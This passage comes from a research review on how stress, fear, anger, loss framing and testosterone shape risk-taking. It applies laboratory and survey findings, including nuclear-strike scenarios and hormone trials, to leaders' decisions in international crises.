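They are harsher about the earlier studies. They think that reports of a general change in taste for risk are not robust, and blame small samples and unmeasured errors. The criticism of sample sizes is well supported, but the explanation based on errors is still a conjecture, because errors did not rise under stress in their own task. That task was deliberately simple, and errors may rise in harder ones like the dice game.

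An experiment with cold water also found that stress had no effect on risk-taking. In *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016) tested 120 people on two days, randomly assigning them to ice water or lukewarm water each day. Each day, the volunteers made 150 choices between a gamble and a sure amount. The researchers separately estimated how much people disliked risk, how heavily they weighed losses and how consistently they chose. Cold water raised cortisol but changed none of the three. On the second day, people were more consistent and more sensitive to losses, so a little practice affected their choices more than stress did.

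Stress may still affect how well people match a bet to the odds. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?*, had 28 young men put a hand in ice water and then sing aloud on camera, while 29 others did easier tasks. The men could stake between 5% and 95% of their money on odds that ranged from even to nine to one. The stressed men adjusted their stakes less than the others did as the odds improved. A leader who responded the same way might not be reckless on average, but would take too much risk when the odds were poor and too little when they were good.

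### When stress makes people more cautious

*Making decisions immediately post-stress* (Mulay, Doehring and colleagues, 2025) found that 40 young adults chose a gamble over a sure sum 37.1% of the time after a stressful task and 40.9% of the time after an easier version of it (p = 0.028). In the stressful version, they spent about five minutes in a brain scanner doing subtractions against a time limit that the computer kept shorter than their own average response time, and they saw harsh comments on their results. They rated their stress at 7.6 out of 10, against 4.1 for the easier version. Immediately after each version, they made 84 choices between a sure sum and a gamble with the same average value.

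The sure sum and the gamble were worth the same on average, so poor arithmetic explains this result less easily than it explains the result of the dice game. But the volunteers may have chosen the sure sum because it took less thought than the gamble, rather than because they had become more cautious. After stress, their scans showed less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control, and Mulay and colleagues suggest that people were choosing with less effort. A leader who did the same would choose whichever option was easiest to understand, which could equally be an air strike or a negotiation.

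Half the volunteers did the stressful version first and made their "calm" choices only about ten minutes later, when they may still have been tense. The order had no detectable effect on how often people gambled, but 20 people in each half is too few to rule one out.

Other experiments found more caution, but in narrower circumstances. In 2009 Anthony Porcelli and Mauricio Delgado found that people gambled less over gains after putting a hand in cold water. In *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk* (2016), Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues tested 26 people two hours after a speech and arithmetic task. Those who had been stressed took fewer risks over gains but not over losses.

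Researchers who test many subgroups are more likely to find an effect in at least one. Of the 16 studies that Parslow and Rose reviewed, eight found that stress increased risk-taking in at least one subgroup or type of choice, six found a decrease in at least one, and 15 found no significant effect in at least one. *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* (Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues, 2014), a study of 75 people, found that stress increased risk-taking only among volunteers whose cortisol rose, and only when they were choosing between possible gains. It found no effect on people's dislike of bets with unknown odds, the kind leaders face in a crisis.

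The evidence on men and women is also mixed. Some studies using a balloon-pumping task found that stress made men bolder and women more cautious. Women were also more cautious under stress in Parslow and Rose's lottery study, but the analysis was not preregistered, and a different statistical method gave an inconclusive result. In another lottery study, the only people who became more cautious were men whose cortisol rose. This evidence gives no good reason to expect stress to make male leaders in particular more reckless.

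### Minutes since the stressor

The disagreement might arise because stress has one effect at first and another later. Bendahan, Goette and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner*, tested this on 352 people. They offered each volunteer a choice between a sure 10 Swiss francs and a lottery for 20, and asked how high the chance of winning would have to be for them to choose the lottery. Someone indifferent to risk would answer 50%. Calm volunteers averaged around 65%.

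Different groups answered immediately after the speech, or 20 or 45 minutes after the stress began. Those who answered immediately accepted lower odds than calm volunteers did. The size of the group implies a d of about 0.5, which would be substantial. The difference had disappeared in the later groups. Bendahan and colleagues describe a shift from boldness to caution, but the late shift towards caution was not significant on its own.

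The late groups had also just done arithmetic, a second stressor, so they were not really 20 or 45 minutes away from stress, as Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge. If only the time since the last stressor mattered, those groups should have taken more risks too.

In an earlier experiment, Stephan Pabst and colleagues found the opposite order. Stressed players of the dice game were more cautious than calm players 5 and 18 minutes after the stress began, but took more risks after 28 minutes. Bendahan and colleagues attribute the difference to the games, because the dice players could lose money and saw the result of each throw, while their own volunteers could only win. That may be right, but Pabst's pattern could also be chance, because the experiment had only about 40 volunteers spread over several conditions. Starcke and Brand found no reliable effect of timing across the studies they pooled.

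The president in the simulation had less than 13 minutes to decide. Bendahan's result would predict more boldness and Pabst's more caution, and neither could be the basis for a warning procedure.

Bendahan and colleagues also ran a version in which a stranger received 10 francs if the volunteer took the sure sum and nothing if the volunteer got the lottery. Stressed volunteers took less account of the stranger than calm ones did, at all three times. *The Effects of Social Context and Acute Stress on Decision Making* found that stressed people gambled more money than calm people but entrusted less to a partner. Both findings are relevant to crises, because a leader's gamble puts other people at risk and restraint often means relying on an adversary to keep a bargain. But the stakes were a few francs or dollars between strangers, and other studies have found that stress makes people more generous.

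### Stress and impatience

A leader can also escalate out of impatience, taking a quick gain instead of waiting for a better settlement. Researchers measure impatience by offering people a choice, such as €20 now or €40 in a month. A 2014 meta-analysis linked stress to a much stronger preference for money now, but it included studies that only asked people how stressful their lives were. People with hard lives may need the money sooner, so those studies cannot show that stress causes impatience.

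In *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024) pooled 11 experiments, with 1,097 participants, that compared people under acute stress with a calm condition. The pooled effect was 0.18 towards impatience, with a 95% interval from 0.57 towards impatience to 0.20 towards patience. Without one extreme study, the effect shrank to 0.03, with an interval from 0.17 towards impatience to 0.11 towards patience. The type of stressor made no significant difference, though only two of the 14 results came from purely physical stressors.

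These findings are among the clearest in this field, but they concern money. Someone who waits a month for €40 only has to put up with the delay, while a leader who waits in a crisis may give the other side time to mobilise.

### Eight days of raised cortisol

All these experiments test people within a couple of hours of a brief stressor, but crises can last for weeks. Drug trials can come closer to that length. A hydrocortisone pill (cortisol as a medicine) raises cortisol levels without a frightening event. In the single-dose trials that Sarmiento and colleagues reviewed, volunteers took more risks after some doses, fewer after others, and the same number after the rest. In *Unpacking the link between hormonal fluctuations and risk-taking*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025) found practically no link between cortisol and risk-taking (g = −0.04) across 66 results from 3,933 people.

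Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues (2014), in *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences*, raised volunteers' cortisol for eight days. They chose the dose to match a 68% rise that one of them, John Coates, had earlier measured in City of London traders over eight days as the market became more volatile. Of the 36 volunteers, 28 took hydrocortisone in one period and a placebo in another, and eight took only the placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who was taking which. The volunteers chose between lotteries for real money on the first and last days of each period.

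On the first day, a dose that more than tripled volunteers' cortisol had no significant effect on their risk-taking. After about a week with cortisol 69% above normal, they had become clearly more cautious. The sure sum they would accept instead of a coin toss for £100 or nothing, which is worth £50 on average, fell from £25 to £14. This shift was about one standard deviation of the differences between people found in other studies, and far larger than any pooled effect of acute stress.

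The trial had only 36 participants, so a result this large needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The men also began to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, while the women did not. That difference is especially uncertain because there were only 20 men and 16 women.

Kandasamy's trial is the closest in length to a two-week crisis such as Israel's in 1967. If its result applies to leaders, prolonged strain should make them more willing to settle. In the dispute over 100 square kilometres, an ultimatum has an even chance of winning all the land or none. A leader who treated risks over land as the volunteers treated risks over money would normally accept a settlement of 25 square kilometres instead, and would accept 14 after a week of strain.

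This result may not apply to leaders in a crisis. The pills raised the volunteers' cortisol without changing their heart rate, and the volunteers did not face danger, lost sleep or responsibility. Nobody has measured a leader's cortisol through a crisis, so we don't know whether it stays high for two weeks. The volunteers could always choose a safer lottery and could only win money, whereas leaders may have no safe option and may see every choice as a loss. Fear, which can make people more pessimistic about risks, and anger could also change a leader's choices in ways that cortisol alone would not.

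The experiments on acute stress are a better model for the sudden moments within a crisis. On 27 October 1962, for example, a Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, and President Kennedy's advisers had to decide within hours whether to strike back. By then they had been under strain for eleven days. None of the experiments described here tested how people react to a sudden shock after a week or more of raised cortisol, the combination that matters most.

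### Direction and size

The pooled evidence slightly favours the view that people take more risks under acute stress, mainly in tasks where taking risks is a mistake. The best single studies since then suggest no effect or slightly more caution. A large average effect in either direction is unlikely, at least for young volunteers playing for small sums.

An average effect near zero can hide large individual differences. Parslow and Rose point out that some people may become bolder under stress and others more cautious. Their experiment could not have detected this because they tested each person only once. Researchers would have to stress the same people many times to see whether each person reacts consistently.

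Suppose that 40% of calm leaders would choose the riskier of two options, and that willingness to take risks follows a bell curve. Starcke and Brand's estimate of the average effect of stress implies that about 47% of leaders would choose the riskier option under stress. Parslow and Rose's estimate implies about 34%.

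## Fear, anger and the prospect of loss

President Kennedy's advisers could see the shooting-down of the American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, for example, as a sign that the crisis was slipping out of control and one wrong move would start a war, or as a deliberate attack that deserved a response. Either interpretation would be stressful, but someone who sees a danger may want to act quite differently from someone who sees an offence. Researchers who measure only how stressed people are will miss this difference, which may be one reason why experiments on stress and risk disagree so much.

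Psychologists call such judgements about what an event means "appraisals". Wayne (2023) sets out the usual account in *Terrified or Enraged*. People feel fear when they judge that they are weak or at risk, and it inclines them to avoid the threat. They feel anger when they blame someone for breaking a rule and think they are strong enough to confront that person.

### Fear and caution

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) pooled 136 effect sizes from 9,544 people. In some studies, experimenters frightened volunteers with film clips, pictures, music or their own memories. In others, they measured people's general anxiety or compared patients with anxiety disorders to other people. People who were more frightened or anxious tended to make safer choices or judge risks to be greater (r = 0.22).

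The studies of patients, whose results averaged 0.33, raise that average. The experiments that frightened volunteers on the spot averaged 0.15, which is probably a better guide to a leader in a crisis. That figure corresponds to a d of about 0.3, so about 62% of frightened volunteers would be more cautious than the average calm one. The effect is larger than Starcke and Brand's estimate for stress (d = 0.17) and is in the opposite direction.

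Individual results ranged from −0.52, a strong link between fear and boldness, to 0.84 in the opposite direction. Wake and colleagues' figures imply that roughly nine-tenths of this variation came from real differences between the studies. Fear had more influence when people could win real money, which explained some of the variation. The amount of fear explained very little. Studies that frightened people more did not find a significantly larger effect, so they give little reason to assume that a terrified president will be more cautious than a worried one.

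An anxious temperament may matter even less. In *Trait Anxiety and Domain-Specific Risk Taking*, Hurd, Price and De Jesus (2024) pooled 40 correlations between anxiety and self-reported risk-taking. The average was −0.04, which is close to zero.

The findings on fear may not apply to crises, for two reasons. First, the studies that Wake and colleagues pooled examined fear that had nothing to do with the choice. A volunteer might remember a frightening night and then bet on a lottery, whereas leaders fear the adversary whose next move they are trying to anticipate. Second, only five of the 136 results came from choices presented as losses. Those averaged −0.05, or slightly towards risk, compared with 0.23 for gains. Five results are too few to establish a difference, but a difference would matter because leaders in a crisis often see only losses.

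### Anger and confidence

In 2001 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported that fear and anger, although both unpleasant, have opposite effects on how people judge and take risks. Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safe options. Angry people gave optimistic estimates, much like those of happy people, and preferred risky options. The pattern appeared both in people prone to one of the emotions and in volunteers the researchers had made angry or afraid. Lerner and Keltner attributed it to how people appraise events, arguing that angry people feel certain about what happened and in control of what comes next, and so judge the odds to be better.

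If that is right, anger makes leaders overconfident rather than fond of risk, so good intelligence could still restrain them, provided they listened to it.

Lerner and three colleagues then tested the idea on a threat to national security. A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they prompted 973 Americans to feel either fear or anger about terrorism. The angry group thought future attacks less likely and supported punitive policies, such as deporting foreigners without valid visas, more strongly. The frightened group showed more support for precautions and for better relations with Muslim countries.

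Anger's effect on people's own risk-taking has held up less well. Lerner helped retest it in *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017), which reports three experiments and a meta-analysis of their data. Anger led men to take more risks but had no such effect on women. This could matter a good deal, since most leaders have been men, but studies of stress have found sex differences inconsistently, and other laboratories need to test this one.

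The fear meta-analysis also gives no support to the idea that anger and fear are opposites. Some experimenters compared frightened volunteers with calm ones, and others compared them with angry ones. If anger makes people bolder than usual, the gap between frightened and angry people should be larger, but it averaged 0.13, against 0.25 between frightened and calm people. The difference could be chance, because only 15 results involved anger.

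The effect may also depend on where the risk comes from. Tamar Kugler, Terry Connolly and Lisa Ordóñez reported in 2012 that frightened people were more cautious than angry people when they bet on a lottery, but angry people were more cautious when the outcome depended on whether another person would cooperate. In a crisis, the main uncertainty is what another government will do. An angry leader might therefore refuse to gamble on the adversary keeping a bargain, a choice that would count as cautious in the experiment but could lead to war.

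In a preregistered experiment in March 2021, Wayne tested emotions about the threat itself. She showed 5,499 American adults an invented news report of a terrorist attack and asked some of them to write about what made them angry, afraid or reassured about terrorism. Both anger and fear increased support for retaliation, but only anger increased the wish to punish the attackers for its own sake. Without prompting, anger was the stronger reaction, and Wayne found the same in social media posts after sixteen real attacks.

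Whether a leader acts from fear or anger could affect how a crisis ends. A frightened leader who thinks the adversary is about to strike may see attacking first as the safe option, but has no reason to attack if a deal removes the danger. An angry leader who wants to punish the adversary may reject the same deal because it leaves the adversary unpunished.

### How military personnel expect to feel

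Paul Slovic, Rose McDermott and Daniel Post, a US Navy commander who used to train advisers on nuclear strikes, asked Americans to imagine a sudden escalation in which an adversary attacked the United States to force it to accept demands. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, reports that 89% of a military sample expected to feel high levels of anger and 29% high levels of fear, so at least 18% expected to feel both.

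Post, Slovic and McDermott do not give the sample size, the participants' ranks or the wording of the questions. The figures probably come from Post's (2023) doctoral work at Brown University, a survey experiment on nuclear weapons and war termination. Without those details it is hard to know how far the figures apply to senior officers, let alone to a president. People are also not very good at predicting their emotions, and members of the armed forces may be more willing to admit to anger than to fear.

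In *Escalating to de-escalate with nuclear weapons*, Post (2024) surveyed a civilian and a military sample, apparently for the same project, about a strategy in which one side escalates sharply, such as with a limited nuclear strike, to frighten the other into ending the war. When he put participants on the receiving end of the escalation, only 30.6% of the civilians and 6.9% of the military sample chose to de-escalate.

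Participants may have fought on for reasons other than anger, and Post gives some that a calm person might accept. A nuclear state that gives in to a limited nuclear strike shows that its own weapons failed to deter one, and it invites another. It may also doubt that an attacker who has broken the rule against using nuclear weapons will stop there. To measure how much anger contributes, an experimenter would have to make randomly chosen participants angry and see whether fewer of them de-escalated than the others. Still, the figures suggest that a state planning to frighten an adversary into submission should not count on fear to be the main response.

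An adversary's anger may also help make a threat dangerous. Pauly and McDermott argue that psychological factors explain how brinkmanship, in which states compete by raising a shared risk of war, can work even when leaders keep control of their nuclear forces. If so, cornering an enraged leader is risky even if no weapon could go off by accident.

### Gains, losses and the reference point

People's choices also depend on what they compare the outcomes with. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this the basis of prospect theory, which they published in 1979. They argued that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, rather than by the total wealth or territory it would leave them with. The reference point is often what they have now, but it may be what they used to have or expected to get.

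The theory's value function describes how good or bad each gain or loss feels. It has two important properties.

- Each additional unit matters less than the one before. The step from 0 to 10 feels bigger than the step from 100 to 110, for losses as well as gains. This makes people prefer a sure gain to a gamble, because doubling the gain doesn't double its value. It makes them prefer a gamble to a sure loss, because doubling the loss doesn't double the pain.
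- A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which is called loss aversion.

Kahneman and Tversky offered 95 people a choice between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them took the sure sum. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. The gamble averaged a gain of 3,200 in the first choice and a loss of 3,200 in the second, so most people took the option with the worse average both times.

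These findings have replicated better than most in this field. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the original questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and found nearly all the same patterns, though they were often weaker. Loss aversion has also held up in an analysis by Alexander Brown and colleagues, who pooled 607 estimates and found that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains.

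In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated from the value function that a gain of x is worth about x to the power of 0.88, and a loss of x is worth −2.25 times that. The estimates came from 25 graduate students choosing between sums of money, so they are only a rough guide to other kinds of decisions, but they are enough to work through an example.

Suppose the settlement in the dispute over 100 square kilometres of land instead gives each state 50. The ultimatum still has an even chance of winning all the land or none, so both options yield 50 on average. The table shows how the choice looks to leaders with different reference points.

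| Land the leader counts as already theirs | Settlement | Ultimatum | Value of settlement | Value of ultimatum | Chance of success needed to prefer the ultimatum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gain of 50 | Gain of 100 or nothing | 31 | 29 | 54% |
| 50 | No change | Gain of 50 or loss of 50 | 0 | −20 | 69% |
| All 100 | Loss of 50 | Loss of 100 or nothing | −70 | −65 | 46% |

The options are identical in every row, but the leader who counts all the land as already lost to the other side settles, while the leader who counts all of it as rightfully held sends the ultimatum. The second leader prefers the gamble because losing the second 50 square kilometres hurts less than losing the first. Loss aversion does not cause this reversal, because when every outcome is a loss, the factor of 2.25 applies to both options and cancels out. Loss aversion mainly favours peace, because it makes a leader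 who is satisfied with the present line require a 69% chance of success before risking it.

Changing the frame from gains to losses lowers the chance of success that a leader needs by only eight percentage points, from 54% to 46%. A leader could easily misjudge the odds by more than that, so in this example a bad estimate would distort the decision as much as the frame. If the settlement offered 60 square kilometres instead of 50, all three leaders would accept it.

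### Using prospect theory to explain crises

The political scientist Jack Levy applied this idea to relations between states. People seem to adjust quickly to a gain and slowly to a loss. If one state seizes the 100 square kilometres, its leaders may soon regard the land as theirs, while the leaders who lost it still judge their position against the old border. Both sides then see any compromise as a loss.

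The table shows why that is dangerous. Two leaders who both count all the land as theirs will each prefer the ultimatum if they think their chance of success is at least 46%, so at even odds both would gamble without either being overconfident. If both regarded the land as a possible gain, each would need a 54% chance, so both would be willing to fight only if at least one overestimated the chance of success.

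In *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998), McDermott used prospect theory to explain decisions such as President Carter's attempt in April 1980 to rescue the Americans held hostage in Tehran. They had been captive for more than five months, negotiations had failed, and Carter was losing support in an election year. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the mission too dangerous and resigned over it. Helicopter failures forced the commander to call it off, and eight servicemen died in a collision during the withdrawal. McDermott argued that Carter believed he had already lost a great deal and accepted a risky operation because it offered a chance to recover everything at once.

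This explanation is plausible, and it fits a president who was usually careful about using force. But Carter might have chosen the rescue for simpler reasons. He may have thought it more likely to work than it was, or concluded that more months of talks would be just as dangerous for the hostages. He also rejected larger military action, so he did not take the riskiest option.

The main objection to explaining leaders' decisions with prospect theory is that historians can rarely establish a leader's reference point without looking at the choice they are trying to explain. If Khrushchev was comparing his position with nuclear equality when he decided to put missiles in Cuba, he was losing, and the gamble fits the theory. If he was comparing it with what he already had, he was trying to make a gain, and the theory would predict more caution. Historians who know that he took the risk will be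 drawn to documents in which he seems to be facing losses, and they will usually find some. Levy raised this problem himself in 1992, and also noted that it is hard to show that a leader's ordinary estimate of costs and benefits wouldn't explain the decision equally well.

To keep hindsight from shaping their judgement of a leader's reference point, researchers could work only from documents written before the leader began to consider the options, without knowing what the leader went on to do. They could then compare their judgements with the choices leaders made across many crises, including those in which leaders held back. This would still be hard to do well, because leaders often describe a position as a loss to win support for a risk they already want to take.

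### An imagined war with Iran

Experimenters avoid the problem by choosing the losses themselves. In 2017 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a survey whose scenario resembled President Truman's position in 1945. Americans read about a war with Iran that the United States would eventually win. They could continue the ground war and lose 20,000 American troops, or end it by dropping a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city. About 56% approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% approved of one that would kill two million, according to Scientific American.

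In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic and colleagues report experiments in which they varied the scenario. They surveyed 2,957 American adults online in autumn 2024, with equal numbers of men and women and nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In the mock news story, Iranian jets sink an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 sailors and injuring 1,178, the same toll as at Pearl Harbor. American troops invade Iran and make slow progress.

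Groups of participants read different estimates of how many more troops would die in the ground war. A nuclear strike would prevent all of these deaths. Half the participants could choose a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and the other half could choose one that would kill two million. The table shows the share who preferred the strike, calculated from counts in the supplement to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*.

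| Expected American deaths if the ground war continued | Preferred a strike killing 100,000 | Preferred a strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| 8,000 | 35.5% | 31.9% |
| 20,000 | 45.9% | 35.9% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

Each figure comes from about 200 people and could be off by six or seven percentage points, so the gaps between neighbouring rows mean little on their own. Overall, support clearly rose with the number of American troops at risk, but much less than proportionally. Multiplying the expected deaths by 400, from 100 to 40,000, raised support for the smaller strike about two and a half times. Support also depended surprisingly little on how many Iranians would die. Until American losses reached 8,000, people were about as willing to kill two million civilians as 100,000.

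Both patterns fit a value function in which each additional death matters less than the one before. To test this more directly, Slovic and colleagues told another group that a strike would cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000, which saves the same number of lives as a cut from 8,000 to zero. They estimated a 98% probability that more people supported the strike when it cut deaths to zero. People may value ending the deaths altogether, or may doubt the point of a strike that leaves 12,000 troops to die, so this isn't a pure test of framing.

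These results support only part of prospect theory. In the story, both the ground war and the strike had certain outcomes, so people were not choosing whether to gamble. The experiments show how people weigh losses of different sizes, but not whether the prospect of loss makes them take risks. A real nuclear strike would be a huge risk, since nobody could guarantee that it would end the war.

### Punishment and the second choice

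Wayne found that anger increases the wish to punish, and Slovic and colleagues found that punitive attitudes were closely related to support for a strike. They asked about eight views, including support for the death penalty, belief in hell and agreement that some people deserve to suffer. Among people who held none or one of these views, 10% preferred the strike that would kill 100,000, compared with 35% of those who held two to four and 47% of those who held five or more. For the strike that would kill two million, the shares were 8%, 28% and 43%. Even the most punitive people rarely chose a strike when the scenario did not include American deaths, so a punitive outlook seems to matter mostly when there is a loss to prevent or avenge.

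Slovic and colleagues conclude that punitiveness explains most of the difference between the parties. Overall, 44% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats preferred the smaller strike, but among highly punitive people the share was 47% in both parties. However, the eight views used to measure punitiveness include opposition to abortion, gun control and illegal immigration, which also distinguish the parties. Comparing Republicans with Democrats who share those views partly removes the difference that the comparison is supposed to explain, which weakens the conclusion. The researchers also did not measure participants' anger, so the link between punitive attitudes and anger in this experiment is an inference.

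Later in the survey, participants learned that the military had revised its plan, and they chose again, this time among the ground war, a nuclear strike killing 100,000 people and one killing two million. Support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40.0% among those who had first seen only the larger strike, but barely changed, from 31.6% to 32.2%, among those who had first seen only the smaller one.

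Part of that rise is consistent, since someone can reasonably prefer the ground war to killing two million people and prefer killing 100,000 people to the ground war. But by this stage both halves of the sample faced the same three options, and they still differed by nearly eight points depending on which strike they had seen first. Considering two million deaths first apparently made 100,000 look acceptable to some people who would otherwise have refused.

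Post, Slovic and McDermott emphasise that 37.4% of respondents changed their preference when the smaller strike became available, but this figure covers only those who had first seen the larger strike. More than half of those who changed moved from the larger strike to the smaller one. Of all the respondents who had first seen the larger strike, about 14% switched from the ground war to a nuclear strike, while 2% switched the other way.

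The participants were members of the public answering questions on their own computers for a small payment. They had no deadline or pressure from others, and no real lives were at stake. Their answers therefore show how much the prospect of loss and the order of the options can influence calm people, but not what fear or anger in a real crisis would add, or whether officials would answer the same way.

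People in the survey also had to choose between options they might never have considered. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated Sagan and Valentino's experiment, they asked some people an open question about what the United States should do. Most rejected both the ground war and the attack on the city, and suggested negotiating, withdrawing or bombing military targets, according to UMass Amherst. Many could not believe that anyone would propose attacking a city full of civilians.

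## Testosterone, power and dominance

Fear and anger can pass within minutes, but people often attribute a leader's belligerence to something more lasting, such as testosterone, the effects of power or a domineering character. These are separate causes, though people easily confuse them because all three fit the image of a strongman. Testosterone is a hormone that men have much more of than women, and experimenters can raise it with a drug. Power is control over things that other people value. Anyone who takes office gains some, and even a mild-mannered prime minister with little testosterone has a great deal. Dominance is a trait, the tendency to gain or keep rank by force or intimidation, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire.

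### A war over diamonds

In the mid-2000s Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott, Stephen Rosen and colleagues tried to connect testosterone with decisions about war. They had about 200 people play a computer game in which each player led an imaginary country, in dispute with another player's country over newly discovered diamonds on their border. Players could spend money on industry or weapons, negotiate, or attack. The researchers were most interested in unprovoked attacks, launched before the other side had used force. They measured testosterone and cortisol in the players' saliva, and before the game they asked players to predict their rank among all the participants.

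The team's first results, published in 2006, showed that the players as a group were overconfident, expecting on average to finish above the middle of the ranking. More overconfident players were more likely to attack, and those who expected to do best tended to do worst. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. McDermott, Johnson and colleagues (2007) reported in *Testosterone and Aggression in a Simulated Crisis Game* that men also lost more of their fights.

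These results suggest that many attackers misjudged their chances and did not simply enjoy a gamble. But the game can't fully separate these explanations, because players who want a fight may overstate their chances of winning. It also doesn't show whether experienced officials are as overconfident as these players.

Players with more testosterone were more likely to attack. But the men had about five times as much testosterone as the women, so this link would have appeared even if the hormone had no effect. Suppose that 40 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women attack in a game, and that every man has five units of testosterone and every woman has one. Testosterone and attacking then have a correlation of about 0.28, even though testosterone does not predict which men attack.

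To find out whether testosterone matters, researchers have to compare men with men and women with women. When the team did this for players' predictions about their own success, the link with testosterone disappeared. McDermott and colleagues concluded that the link with aggression was also hard to separate from other differences between the sexes. The game therefore gives no good reason to think that a man with high testosterone is more likely to start a war than a man with low testosterone. The difference between men and women could come from upbringing, experience with computer games, or players' ideas of how a man should behave in a war.

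The researchers had expected winning to raise a player's testosterone, as it does in some sports, but it didn't. Players with more cortisol in their saliva also attacked less. That would fit the drug trial by Kandasamy and colleagues, in which a week of raised cortisol made people more cautious. But people with high cortisol may differ from others in many ways, and the pattern may not hold for everyone. In a different experiment, *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome*, higher cortisol went with less aggression in men who competed alone, but with more aggression in women.

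### Measuring fingers

Some researchers treat a low ratio of index to ring finger length as a sign of high testosterone exposure before birth. Men tend to have lower ratios than women. McIntyre, Barrett and colleagues (2007), in *Finger length ratio (2D : 4D) and sex differences in aggression*, compared this ratio with unprovoked attacks among 176 players of the same game. Men attacked more than women, and players with a low ratio attacked more than players with a high one. Each difference remained when the researchers allowed for the other.

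They also gave the players personality questionnaires. Men who scored high on narcissism had more than ten times the odds of attacking that other men had. If 5% of the other men attacked, for example, ten times the odds would mean that about 34% of the narcissistic men did. This estimate comes from only the men among 176 players, so the true effect could be far smaller. Researchers have since looked for something similar in American presidents.

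Contrary to the researchers' predictions, the chance of an attack did not rise steadily with how stressed the players felt in their lives or with their social dominance orientation. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others, which is not the same as a domineering manner towards other people. None of the traits the researchers measured explained why men attacked more than women.

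The finger result is probably weak evidence about testosterone, because it is doubtful that finger ratio measures it. *No Evidence for a Relationship Between Hair Testosterone Concentrations and 2D:4D Ratio* measured testosterone in hair, which reflects about three months of the hormone, and found no link between it and finger ratio, risk-taking or overconfidence. That study concerns adult levels, so it can't settle what happens before birth. *Do sex hormones at birth predict later-life economic preferences?* comes closer. It followed a little over 200 people from birth and found that testosterone at birth did not significantly predict willingness to take risks. Those with more testosterone at birth were, if anything, less keen to compete as adults.

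### A thousand men and a nasal gel

Even a link among men alone would not prove that testosterone causes anything. Young men have more testosterone than old men and also take more risks, and age could explain both. A better test is to give some men testosterone and others a placebo. Several teams have done this, but their samples were small. The experiments that found significant effects on economic choices had between 24 and 118 participants and often contradicted each other.

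Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, ran a far larger trial, with 1,000 men aged 18 to 45 at three sites in Ontario. Half took a nasal gel containing 11 mg of testosterone, a dose that raises testosterone in the blood by 60 to 80%, and half took a placebo gel. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew who had received which. Half an hour later, the men made a series of choices for real money. The researchers published their analysis plan in the first months of recruitment, before they looked at any data.

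One study tested nine predictions from earlier research about how testosterone affects men's behavior. Testosterone was expected to make men take more risks, worry less about losses, compete more readily and give away less money. It was also expected to change how they behaved in bargaining games, how far they trusted and repaid a partner, and how sensitive they were to the cost of giving to charity. None of the predictions came true.

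The bargaining result is the most relevant to a crisis. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a way to split $10, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who rejects an unfair offer gives up money to avoid being treated badly, much like a leader who refuses a humiliating settlement. Men who had taken testosterone rejected 1.5 percentage points more of the unfair offers than men who had taken a placebo. The 95% interval ran from 2.6 points fewer to 5.6 points more, so the difference could easily be chance.

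The groups differed by a d of about 0.08 towards risk, with a 95% interval from about 0.05 towards caution to 0.21 towards risk. The trial therefore cannot rule out a slight push towards risk, but it does rule out one large enough to concern a government. For the other main outcomes, Dreber and colleagues found strong evidence against effects larger than about 0.15 to 0.25. The men's natural testosterone levels did not predict their choices either.

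Nadler, Wibral and colleagues (2024), in *Does a single dose of testosterone increase willingness to compete*, found no detectable effect on competing, confidence or risk-taking, even with waits much longer than half an hour. They tested 91 men in one trial and 242 in another, about four hours after the dose or the next day. Sánchez Rodríguez, Bailo and colleagues (2026), in *No relationship between testosterone and risk aversion*, reported on a trial closer to the length of a crisis. Researchers injected healthy young men with 200 mg of testosterone or a placebo each week for 28 days, while the men ate far too little. The testosterone had no consistent effect on risk-taking, aggression or competition.

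All these trials tested men, mostly young ones, whereas many leaders are in their sixties. The trials also cannot rule out effects of testosterone in the womb or at puberty, when it shapes the developing brain.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues pooled 94 results from 52 studies, with 17,340 participants, and found almost no correlation between testosterone and risk-taking (−0.002, 95% interval −0.043 to 0.039). A year earlier, Yuan and colleagues had pooled 162 results from 8,676 people and found that testosterone was linked to slightly more risk-taking (g = 0.22, interval 0.14 to 0.30).

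These estimates conflict, because an effect of 0.22 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11, well outside the range that Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues found.

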